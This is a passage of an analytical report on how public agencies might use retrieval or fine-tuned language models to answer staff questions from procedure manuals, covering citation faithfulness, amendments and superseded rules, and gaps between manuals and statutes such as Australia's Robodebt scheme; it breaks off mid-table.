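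Testing faithfulness requires changing the documents and asking again, which the audit did not do. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer from retrieved passages. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and repeated the question.

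The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70 per cent of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent if the model had already cited it for something else.

These figures need a control, because a model might have cited some of those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B with and without the added words. When a passage already had a citation for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in the answer in every control run, so a simple count of citations to such passages does not measure the effect of the added words.

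Adding four words to a relevant but uncited passage made the model cite that passage for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 3 per cent on one drawn from the web. The control rate for such passages was zero. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in its prompt.

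Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. An agency can't assume that training a model for accuracy will also make its citations more faithful.

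Moving the citation this way shows that the model partly chooses citations by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have found the Joker actor's name in the article and then attached the wrong number. The added words also made the cartoon passage seem to lend the claim some support.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer directly, using the method described above for changing clause 12.4 to 17 days. If the model had answered with a date or other value that was also in the retrieved passages, they replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. They attributed answers with the new value to the passages and answers with the old one to memory.

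The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, drew 1.2 per cent of its classifiable answers from memory. The largest, with 14 billion, drew 13.3 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B drew 15.7 per cent. The four larger models gave a citation for 89 to 100 per cent of their answers from memory, about the same share as for their answers from the passages.

The rates also depended on how far the researchers moved the dates. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share from memory was 8.5 per cent when they changed a date by 2 to 5 years and 17.6 per cent when they changed it by more than a century. A model may be more likely to accept a plausible change, which is mildly reassuring for an agency that moves a deadline from 10 days to 14.

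The questions were about well-known facts on Wikipedia. A model is less likely to have memorised a manual that has never left the agency's network, so it is less able to answer from memory instead of from the retrieved text. Fine-tuning the model on the manual removes that safeguard, so an agency that combines fine-tuning with retrieval would have more reason to test whether the model's citations are faithful, particularly after an amendment.

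In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the altered value but added the value it had learned in training and a warning that the source looked wrong. The researchers had not planned for this behavior. It could help a clerk if the search has returned an outdated clause, but if the clause is new and correct, the warning might persuade the clerk to use the old number.

Abbas and colleagues checked whether passages supported the answers, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. This checker did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. They attribute this to models answering from memory and picking a passage that agrees. That explanation fits ordinary use but not their test, where the old value was no longer in any passage. For Qwen 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer, yet the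 checker rated them as slightly better supported than the rest. A plain text search of the cited passage for the number would have caught all 35. An agency should run that search on every answer that contains a number, although it can't detect an answer from memory that happens to match the clause.

The best signal they found compares the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, it ranks them correctly about 79 per cent of the time. That is too weak for routine use because answers from memory are rare. If 80 of every 1,000 answers come from memory and it catches 70 per cent of them, at that accuracy it would also flag roughly 27 per cent of the other 920. The agency would get 56 correct warnings and about 250 false ones.

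Repeating the question with an altered number gives clearer evidence, and the agency could do it for each answer as well as in testing. At the prices assumed earlier, a second run with five passages would add about $25 a day in prompt tokens for 10,000 questions. The result would show whether the number in the answer depended on the passages, and the agency could store it with the answer. The method works only when there is a number or similar value to alter, so it would be hard to apply to a judgement about "good cause". On a set of questions that called for long explanations, only 132 of 800 answers contained such a value.

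An appeal body needs clause 12.4 and evidence that the clerk relied on it. Retrieval supplies the clause whether or not the model used it, so the result of the faithfulness test would help the appeal body little. The test is more useful to the auditor who has to decide whether to trust the system's records.

### Tracing an answer from a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model that works without retrieval has no passage in its prompt for an engineer to alter. Any evidence of an answer's source has to be in the training data or the model's output.

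Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer. Koh and Liang introduced them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In principle, the agency could retrain the model without clause 12.4 and see whether it still answers "10 days". An influence function approximates that experiment without retraining. For an answer $a$ and a training example $z$, the score is

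$$I(z) = \nabla\ell(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z)$$

$\nabla\ell(a)$ and $\nabla\ell(z)$ show how the loss on the answer and on the example changes with each model weight, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. A positive score means counting the example more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A team at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models of up to 52 billion weights. The scores estimate cause, so they are the closest thing fine-tuning has to a faithfulness test. An auditor could use them to discover, for example, that an old copy of the manual led to a wrong answer.

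Methods that trace a fine-tuned model's answer to its training data would be of little help in an appeal. They produce a ranked list of training examples, and credit for an answer such as "10 days" may be spread over hundreds of them. If the agency trained on paraphrases, the top result may be a sentence that another model wrote, which has no legal standing. The agency would at least have to record which clause each paraphrase came from.

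Matching the output to training text is simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data within seconds. It works on the institute's OLMo models because the institute has published the trillions of tokens it trained them on. An agency usually has no access to a commercial model's original training data, but it could search its own fine-tuning text in the same way.

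A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from there. "10 days" is also far too short to identify one clause. If the answer repeats a whole sentence of clause 12.4, the search will find the clause, and an appeal body can read it. But the agency would have found its source after the answer was written. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added in this way as unfaithful by design. Under *Chenery*, the clause would be a proper ground for the decision only if the clerk had relied on it at the time.

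The third approach is to train the model to cite its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each training document and taught a small model to give the right identifier with its answer. They tested this on biographies of invented people and found that the model needed varied versions of the documents in training, as it does to learn facts in general. For the missed interview, the training text would link the 10-day wait to "clause 12.4", and the model would learn to output both. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), Huang and colleagues got better citations by also training on generated questions and answers that linked facts to documents in both directions.

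The model still produces the identifier from its weights, so the identifier can be wrong in the same way as the answer. The University of Toronto's dentistry model, for example, invented some document references and misused real ones. Software can catch both kinds of error by looking up the cited clause and showing it to the clerk. An appeal body could then use the clause as it would one found by search. But the agency has then built a form of retrieval that uses the model's memory to search, and it still has to maintain an index of current clauses.

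### Whether readers check the source

Critics argue that citations make wrong answers more convincing, and there is some experimental support for this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

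Most people don't check the sources behind an AI answer. The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably casual, and staff who have to answer for a decision should check more often. Still, the lawyer in *Farris* had a professional duty to check and 40 years' experience, and he filed an AI draft with the false quotations in it after spending six hours working on it, by the Sixth Circuit's account. The court refused to pay him for the appeal and removed him from it.

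Earlier in 2026, the same court had sanctioned two lawyers whose briefs contained more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. Cases like these reach the courts because somebody failed to check the citations, so they can't show how often lawyers do check them.

Making citations easier to check is a better solution than removing them, because a clerk who doubts an uncited answer has to search the manual from the beginning. A two-line clause is much quicker to verify than a judgment, and the system can display it next to the answer with the number highlighted. The Chinese system that Wang and colleagues describe puts a marker on each claim and begins every answer with a notice telling staff to consult the original text. Some of its users write formal replies and need the citation as much as the answer. Wang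 and colleagues do not report how often staff follow this notice, and people tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

Before an agency relies on staff to catch wrong citations, it can measure how often they do. In a training exercise, it could give clerks a set of answers, some of which cite the wrong clause, and count how many of those errors they report.

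## Keeping up with amended and superseded procedures

A large manual changes almost every working day. SSA's *POMS Recent Changes* lists 44 amendments that take effect between 24 September and 19 November 2026, each covering one subchapter. Eighteen take effect in the two weeks to 7 October, or about nine a week. Those weeks include the start of the federal fiscal year, so they may be busier than most. The other 26 take effect later, so SSA announces some changes weeks before staff have to follow them.

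The list also shows that SSA keeps some old rules on purpose. On 30 October it replaces several medical listings, the criteria for deciding whether an impairment is disabling. It moves the old ones to sections with titles such as "Obsolete Cardiovascular Listings from 01/06/86 to 10/29/26", presumably for cases that depend on an earlier date. A model that follows the manual therefore has to apply the new listings in most cases and the old ones in some.

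### The amendment of 1 July

Suppose the agency in the invented example signs its bulletin on 20 June. If it uses retrieval, an employee writes out clause 12.4 as amended and records 1 July as its first day in force and 30 June as the old version's last. Software computes a vector for the new text and adds it to the index, which takes seconds. It also clears any saved answers that contain the old number. The agency can do all of this in June, since a date filter will switch to the new version at midnight on the 30th.

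Fine-tuning takes more work:

1. The agency finds every training example that depends on the 10-day wait. Some don't contain the number, such as a worked case that ends with a denial on a particular date.
2. Someone rewrites those examples and checks them. SSA's notices would help here, because they explain what changed and why, as Cronenberg (2024), in *Recently updated policies*, points out.
3. Engineers train a new model on the corrected data.
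4. They test whether it answers "14 days" however a clerk words the question, and whether its answers about other clauses have got worse.
5. They put it into service on 1 July and not before, unless they have also trained it to take account of the date.

At nine amendments a week, few agencies would go through these steps for each one. If the agency retrained once a month, about 39 changes would build up between versions, and a typical change would take two weeks to reach the model. Until then, the model would give the old rule unless the agency supplied the new one by retrieval.

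The agency also needs to know that the old number is no longer in use. In an index, an employee can check that the old version has an end date. With a fine-tuned model, the agency can only ask questions and count the errors. If the model gives the old number 1 per cent of the time, it has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Getting 300 correct answers in a row is good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but only for questions like those in the test, and each amendment needs its own test questions.

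### Why the old answer survives training

Training in step 3 can start from the model already in service or from the original one. The model in service has learned from many examples to connect "10" with missed interviews. New examples make "14" more likely, but mainly for questions worded like them, so a clerk who words the question differently may still get "10". This may be one reason the models in *FineTuneBench* correctly answered only 19 per cent of altered questions about updated facts.

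Starting again from the original model avoids the problem, provided the agency corrects all its training data. LoRA makes this easier because the engineers can discard the old matrices and train new ones. But if the manual is public, the original model may have learned "10 days" from a copy on the web, and the agency can't change what the vendor trained it on.

Model editing is an attempt to change one fact without retraining. The best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. They treat a weight matrix $W$ in one of the feed-forward layers as a store of facts. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a vector $v = Wk$ that carries the associated fact comes out. To make the subject $k_*$ produce a new fact $v_*$, the simplest edit is

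$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other subject $k$, the output shifts by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

If "missed interview" and "missed payment" have vectors of length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, an edit that changes the output for missed interviews shifts the output for missed payments 90 per cent as much, so the payment deadline may change too. ROME and MEMIT adjust the formula so that it disturbs ordinary inputs less, but an edit to one subject can still change the output for a very similar one. Kaplan and colleagues used the same kind of dot product to explain why new facts overwrite old ones in ordinary fine-tuning.

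An edit may also change too little. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update other facts that followed from the edited one. For example, a model might give the new wait of 14 days but still calculate a claimant's deadline using the old 10. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Repeated edits also cause cumulative damage. When Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another, models lost earlier edits and general abilities, slowly at first and then abruptly. Xu and colleagues add that editing suits only single, self-contained facts, whereas an amendment often rewrites a procedure with several branches.

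### Continual learning

Continual learning aims to train a model repeatedly without losing what it learned before. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, which has very many slots but uses only a few for each token. They updated only the slots that the new text used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned new facts as well as it did under full fine-tuning or LoRA, and forgot far less. Most models have no memory layer, so an agency would need a model built with one.

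Self-distillation limited forgetting to about 2 points in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, and it needs no special layer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that fits amendments well. The model first answers with the new material in its prompt, and is then trained to give similar answers without it. For clause 12.4, the new material would be the bulletin. The method taught new material better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting.

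RING, the system that trains a model to search its own weights, also held up well under repeated training. Xu and colleagues added between 20,000 and 100,000 news documents in sequence. With full fine-tuning, accuracy fell from about 27 per cent to about 12 as the number of documents grew, while RING stayed above 30. Replaying earlier data helped both methods, with full fine-tuning levelling off at around 18 per cent and RING staying above 33.

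These experiments mostly test whether a model keeps old knowledge while it adds more. After an amendment, the model must lose one old fact and keep the facts around it. Protection against forgetting could make this harder. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used holds a model close to a saved copy of itself, so if that copy answers "10 days", the penalty discourages the correction. An agency would have to leave amended clauses out of the penalty. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RING needs further training whenever its documents change.

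### Two versions that read alike

Adding an amended clause to an index doesn't ensure that the search returns it, because the old version has a nearly identical vector. If the old version says 10 days, it may even rank first when a clerk asks, "Is it still 10 days?"

de Martim gives an example from Brazil's constitution. Article 6 lists social rights, and an amendment in 2000 added housing. Asked whether a right to housing existed in 1999, a system that searches by similarity may find today's text and wrongly answer yes. The successive versions share nearly all their words, so nothing in the similarity score favours the one for 1999.

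An agency could give current documents a bonus in the ranking, but an old document's higher similarity score can outweigh it. With a bonus of 0.03, a current clause that scores 0.90 still ranks below an old one that scores 0.95. Wang and colleagues rejected this design and instead filter documents by version and scope before ranking them. But one wrong date can cause a filter to remove the right document. Their system therefore excludes a document only when its confidence in the recorded details is high, and otherwise just adjusts the ranking. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time.

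They also store "replaced by" as a separate field instead of adding a line to the document's text. An agency usually learns that a rule has been superseded long after indexing it. Correcting the field then takes one edit, whereas changing the text requires computing new vectors. A line of text also works only if the model picks it out from several passages.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with Google's Gemini File Search, a hosted service that indexes and searches documents for its customers. Both received the same collection of about 73,000 documents and the same 200 questions. GPT-5.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 based on how many of the expected points the answer covered. "Partial" questions are ones the documents only partly answer.

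| | Hosted service | Wang and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 questions | 88.1 | 97.7 |
| 106 simple questions | 91.1 | 99.0 |
| 81 complex questions | 86.6 | 96.8 |
| 13 partial questions | 73.1 | 92.3 |

The overall gap is 9.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8). Some of the hosted service's errors would be serious at a public counter. For example, one district pays certain doctoral graduates a talent allowance of 200,000 yuan, but the service gave the amount as 80,000 yuan, with citations.

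The test doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from the filters. The company that sells the system ran the test, and its staff approved the questions and expected answers. The two systems also differ in their language model, index and answer format. The hosted service scored zero on 15 questions, six because its response was empty and two because its answer had no citation. Full marks on those eight would have raised its average by 4 points and cut the gap to 5.6. Wang and colleagues describe the other seven answers as substantively wrong but don't show that any resulted from an outdated version. They also ran the hosted service without adding rules for version or scope, as many customers would at first, though customers could configure it better.

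In the test's one clear case of supersession, a city's 2023 guideline expired in May 2025 and a separate 2024 document then applied. Both systems answered the question correctly. Wang and colleagues could measure what the filters contribute by running their own system without them on questions where an old version competes with a new one. They have published the questions, answers and scores, so others can at least check how the answers were marked.

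### An amendment that does not resemble the question

A bulletin can also be hard to find because its wording is so different from the question's. If it contains only "in clause 12.4, for 10 substitute 14", a search for "missed interview" will find the old clause but not the bulletin, which doesn't include the word "interview".

Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, measures how often this happens. He writes $d \rightsquigarrow d'$ when document $d'$ supersedes $d$. If $A$ is the set of documents that a search finds, the system should first add everything that supersedes them and then keep only what nothing else supersedes:

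$$\mathrm{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d \rightsquigarrow d' \text{ for some } d \in A\}$$

$$\mathrm{front}(S) = \{d \in S : \text{no } d' \in S \text{ has } d \rightsquigarrow d'\}$$

For a missed interview, $A$ contains the old clause 12.4, $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ adds the bulletin, and $\mathrm{front}(\mathrm{cl}(A))$ keeps only the bulletin.

Bacellar collected pairs of real documents in which, by his account, the later one supersedes the earlier. Each pair is a security warning and the software release that fixed the flaw, a US Supreme Court decision and the decision that overruled it, or a drug label and a recall notice. He compared keyword search and dense retrieval with a two-stage method that searches for the earlier document, then follows a recorded link, such as the flaw's reference number, to the later one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the later document was among the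 top five results.

| | Pairs | Keyword search (BM25) | Dense retrieval | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security warnings | 159 | 13.8 | 27.0 | 97.5 |
| Supreme Court decisions | 122 | 89.3 | 17.2 | 92.6 |
| Drug recalls | 500 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 77.4 |

Keyword search did well on court decisions because a court that overrules a case names it. An agency's bulletin usually names the clause it amends, so a second search for the clause number, such as "12.4", should often find the bulletin. On the security warnings, larger embedding models did no better than a small one. Training the search on 127 of those pairs didn't help either, although that is a small training set.

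The two-stage results depend on the links between earlier and later documents. Once the first search finds the earlier document, a correct link leads straight to the later one, so the method can fail only if the first search fails or the link is ambiguous. An agency would have to record which bulletin amends which clause before it could expect similar results. The recall data are also a weak example of supersession, because a recall usually takes particular batches off sale and leaves the drug's approval in place.

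Bacellar's formula would handle many amendments badly because it treats documents as wholes. It would keep the bulletin and discard clause 12.4, although everything in the clause except the number is still in force. An agency can avoid this by indexing the full clause as amended, which also solves the search problem because the new text mentions interviews. De Martim notes that amending laws usually state only the change, so reconstructing a provision means applying each change in order. He argues that software should do this by fixed rules before anyone asks a question, rather than have a language model work it out each time.

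### A model that keeps to the old rule

A model can give the old answer even when the right text is in its prompt. Bacellar asked GPT-4o-mini whether each of the 159 software flaws had a fix, and all of them did. With dense retrieval, the model wrongly said in 39 per cent of cases that no fix existed. With the two-stage method, the prompt included the release containing the fix 97.5 per cent of the time, yet the model still made this error in 16 per cent of cases. None of the release notes gives the reference number of the flaw it fixes, so the model may have failed to connect the note to the flaw rather than answered from memory.

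*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) directly tests what models do when a document conflicts with their memory. The researchers altered facts such as drug doses and dates in documents, then asked models about them. The models often adopted the false value even when they had answered correctly without the document. They were more likely to keep their own answer when they were confident of it or when the altered value was far from it. Abbas and colleagues also found that models were more likely to reject values far from their own answer.

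A model might therefore be less likely to follow a change from 10 days to 90 than the change to 14. But a model that readily follows documents will probably also follow an outdated clause if the search returns one, so the date filter matters more than the model's judgement.

Fine-tuning on the manual makes the model more confident of the old rule, and so more likely to keep applying it after an amendment. When Liu and colleagues stated a policy change in the prompt, the models they had trained on the old version performed much worse than the model that had not been trained on the policy but had it in its prompt. An agency that uses both methods should therefore test each amended clause with the new text in the prompt and count how often the model still gives the old number.

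### Partial changes and withdrawals

Some amendments replace a rule for only some cases. If the bulletin extends the wait to 14 days only for claimants notified by post, the 10-day wait still applies to everyone else, so it would be wrong to mark the old clause as superseded. The index should keep both versions, each labeled with the group it covers, and the system has to find out how the agency notified the claimant. Fine-tuning a model on new examples about posted notices could also change its answers for claimants notified by telephone, because the questions are so similar.

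Amendments can also expire. In April 2024, the US Department of Veterans Affairs issued Notice 24-12, which updates one appendix of its handbook on contract security and expires on 30 October 2026. The expiry date alone doesn't show whether the old appendix will then return or a permanent revision will replace it, so someone has to record which applies.

When an agency withdraws a procedure without replacing it, there is no newer version for the search to find. VA lists 49 notices that rescind earlier directives, handbooks and manual chapters, including one from 2009 that withdrew a manual chapter on data archiving. If such a chapter stays in an index, it will be the best match for a question on its subject. The agency has to link the notice to the chapter and give the chapter an end date.

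Training a model to forget a withdrawn rule is harder than teaching it a replacement, because the agency has no new answer to substitute for the old one. It could train the model to say that the rule no longer exists, but the model may say so only when a question is worded like the training examples. Fine-tuning the original model again without the withdrawn rule is more reliable, unless the original model already knew the rule.

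### The rule on an earlier date

A claimant misses an interview on 28 June, and a clerk takes up the case on 9 July. Under the old clause the wait ended on 8 July, and the clerk may deny the claim. Under the new one it runs until 12 July. Version $v$ of a clause, in force from $s_v$ until just before $e_v$, applies on date $t$ if

$$s_v \le t < e_v$$

The software can apply this test easily once it has been told whether $t$ is the date of the interview or the date of the decision. That is a legal question, which the bulletin should answer. If it doesn't, a general rule helps. WCB-Alberta's *History of changes to the Policies and Information Manual* (2026) reports that the Canadian workers' compensation board has a new policy of applying changes prospectively unless they explicitly state otherwise. An agency with such a rule would still have to decide which event counts, and a system that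 lacks the date of that event should ask the user for it.

For questions about the past, a retrieval index can select a version of each clause separately. One case may need different dates for different rules, such as the interview date for the notice period and the decision date for the appeal procedure. An agency could keep each old fine-tuned model, but each would reflect the whole manual at a single date. Training could instead include the dates in every example, so that the model learns "10 days until 30 June, 14 days from 1 July", but the model would then have to retain both numbers and the date of the change for every clause that has ever changed.

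Each record also needs a second date, the day it was loaded into the system. Suppose the bulletin takes effect on 1 July but an employee doesn't load it until 3 July. A clerk who asks on 2 July still gets "10 days". An auditor will later want to know both which rule was in force that day and which rule the system contained. De Martim uses database researchers' terms, calling the effective date valid time and the loading date transaction time, and argues that a legal retrieval system must store both. He doesn't test a system built this way.

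The date an agency archives a procedure can easily be mistaken for the date the procedure went out of force. SSA's *Archived POMS Titles* (2025) gives an archive date for each old version of a section. It lists one section on medical equivalence more than a dozen times, always with the date 26 December 2023. Successive versions can't all have gone out of force on the same day, so the date probably records when SSA moved them into the archive. Software that took it as the date each version expired would treat all of them as in force until then.

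A rule's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. De Martim describes how Brazil's courts reversed themselves over whether the presumption of innocence allows imprisonment before a final judgment. They allowed it in 1991, stopped it in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and stopped it again in 2019, although the constitutional clause never changed. If a court reinterprets "good cause" for missing an interview, clause 12.4 will have no new version for a filter to select. The agency has to record the ruling as a dated event that affects the clause, or the system will return the text without the new interpretation.

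## Which method reveals gaps between guidance and mandate

From 1 July, a date filter will give every clerk the 14-day version of clause 12.4. A clerk who follows it can still break the law, because the statute requires 15 days' notice. To discover this, someone has to find the current versions of the manual and the statute and then compare them.

### Kinds of gap

Let $S$ be the set of cases in which the statute allows the agency to deny a claim, $M$ the set in which the manual tells staff to deny it, and $P$ the set in which staff actually do. The unlawful part of the manual is

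$$M \setminus S$$

which contains the cases in $M$ that are not in $S$. Counting from the interview, the amended clause lets staff deny a claim from the 15th day and the statute from the 16th, so $M \setminus S$ contains denials on the 15th day. Before 1 July it contained denials from the 11th day to the 15th. The bulletin made the gap smaller without closing it.

A manual can depart from the mandate in several ways:

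- It contradicts the statute, as clause 12.4 does.
- It narrows a protection. The statute excuses anyone with "good cause" for missing an interview, but the manual accepts only illness and bereavement.
- It widens a power. The statute allows denial for a missed interview, and the manual adds missed telephone calls.
- It is silent. The statute requires the agency to offer an interpreter, and no clause mentions one.

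The last kind of gap is between $P$ and $M$. If one office denies claims after 7 days to clear a backlog, its practice departs from both the manual and the statute. Practice can also be more lawful than the manual, for example when cautious staff always wait 20 days.

Software can find differences between the two texts, but many are harmless, so finding one doesn't establish a gap. A manual that set the wait at 20 days would comply with a 15-day minimum. Agencies also write guidance to make vague statutes precise, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes. A list of acceptable excuses might therefore be a fair reading of "good cause" or an unlawful narrowing of it, and a court may have to decide which.

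### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a gap can last even when many people could see it. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, designed the scheme to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that the report had been right, and it demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

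Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all. She may need payslips from years earlier to clear herself, since the scheme went back to 2010–11.

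The Social Security Act 1991 didn't allow this. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme failed to follow the method of calculating income that the Act mandates or implies, and that its results were often inaccurate. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted by ANU Reporter, said it had long been known that many recipients don't have stable earnings throughout the year. A second gap concerned penalties. In a passage of the Royal Commission's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the Commissioner explains that a penalty required compelling evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have rested on the assumption that an averaged debt was enough evidence.

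Lawyers saw the main problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 they advised the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. DSS raised the need for new legislation with DHS in early 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet that March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS official had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the proposal.

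Later checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and decided that the scheme was consistent with the legislation, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against averaging. The Canberra Times reports that DHS carried on and did not appeal, and that an appeal would have made the cases public. Alan Tudge, a former minister for human services, told the Royal Commission that he understood averaging had been in use for decades and that it had not occurred to him that it might be unlawful (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'*, 2023). The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year.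 The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

Suppose a DHS employee in 2018 had used a retrieval system whose index contained the Act, the procedure and everything the two departments had on file about averaging. The 2014 legal advice was against the scheme. A 2017 advice supported it, though the Royal Commission later found that advice incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who gave it. The Ombudsman's report also supported the scheme. A system that prefers recent documents would have favoured the incorrect advice, and a model that detected the conflict with the Act would have had two reputable documents in its prompt that contradicted that finding. Legal advice and an Ombudsman's report are not part of the mandate, so the index needs to record each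 document's rank as well as its date.

The rule that caused the harm was also built into software, and a tool that reads only the manual can miss such a rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny, and that it consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. An agency comparing its procedures with its mandate would have to include those business rules.

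DHS's successor, Services Australia, has since corrected its guidance. *LEX 76259*, an instruction released through the freedom-of-information website Right to Know, tells staff that it is not lawful to calculate employment income debts solely from averaged annual tax data. A model trained on the earlier procedure would have misstated the law as confidently as a model trained on this instruction would state it correctly.

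### Clause 12.4 in the weights

A model trained only on the manual will answer "10 days" or "14 days". If a clerk asks whether the wait is lawful, the model has no separate text to check, and nothing in the manual indicates that anything is wrong.

The model may know the statute anyway, since most statutes are public and its developer probably trained it on some of them. It would then have to recall both numbers and compare them, which the models in *FineTuneBench* could not do reliably. It would also need a reason to compare them, which a question like "How long do I wait?" doesn't provide.

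Training on the statute as well as the manual creates a different difficulty. Suppose the 14-day wait appears 40 times in the training data, in the clause, its paraphrases and some worked cases, and the 15-day minimum appears once. Where the context doesn't reveal which text a number comes from, the model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match those frequencies:

$$p(14)=\frac{40}{41}\approx 0.976 \qquad p(15)=\frac{1}{41}\approx 0.024$$

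After training, the legal conflict appears only as a 2 per cent chance of a different answer, and nothing in the weights marks 15 as the number with the higher authority. De Martim, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, similarly argues about legal text in general that a rule is valid because it meets the legal system's own criteria, regardless of how often it appears in a collection of documents.

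The agency can reduce the confusion by naming the source in every training example, so that "under the statute" and "under clause 12.4" lead to different numbers. It could also train the model on the sentence "clause 12.4 sets 14 days but the statute requires 15", but only after somebody has found the gap.

### Clause 12.4 in the index

Retrieval can put the manual and the statute side by side, but only if the agency has indexed the statute. This step is easy to leave out because a staff assistant usually starts as a better way to search the manual. Dua's prototype in California, for instance, covers a single manual.

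The search also has to return the statute along with the clause. A statute might provide that "no adverse determination shall issue for non-attendance until fifteen days after service of notice", which has few words in common with "How long do I wait after a missed interview?" If the software keeps five passages, all five may be clauses about interviews, with the statute left out. One remedy is to link each clause to the section of the statute that governs it and always fetch both. But a drafter who overlooked the notice requirement when writing the clause will probably overlook it again when recording the link.

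Finally, the model has to compare the clause with the statute. If the prompt tells it to answer from the manual, it may give 14 days and leave out the statute. The agency should explicitly ask the model whether someone could follow the clause exactly and still breach the statute.

An audit could put the same question to the model for every clause in the manual, without waiting for a clerk to ask about interviews, and repeat it after each amendment. POMS has roughly 10 million tokens, which would make 20,000 passages of 500 tokens. If each passage went into a prompt with 2,000 tokens of statute and produced a 100-token answer, the audit would use 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, costing $58 at the prices assumed earlier. Paying lawyers to read the results would cost far more, by an amount that depends on how accurate the results are.

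### Conflicts that do not read alike

The closest measurement comes from police manuals. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system on trial at one US police department, whose library has about 84 documents and nearly 20,000 sections. The system sorts pairs of sections into four groups. Two sections conflict if an officer cannot follow both, are redundant if one could be removed without loss, and are similar if a person revising one would need to read the other. All other pairs are different.

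The system works in two ways. The simpler one uses dense retrieval to find each section's nearest neighbours, and a language model judges each pair. The other is a cascade that doesn't use similarity. A cheap model rewrites one document as a list of single-sentence requirements, then checks every section of a second document against that list and flags anything that might be related. A stronger model then confirms or rejects each flagged pair.

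Baker and colleagues tested both methods on 302 pairs from the department's own policies, of which 26 were conflicts, 57 redundant, 44 similar and 175 different. The table gives recall, the share of pairs each method labelled correctly. "All" excludes the different pairs.

| | Conflict | Redundant | Similar | All |
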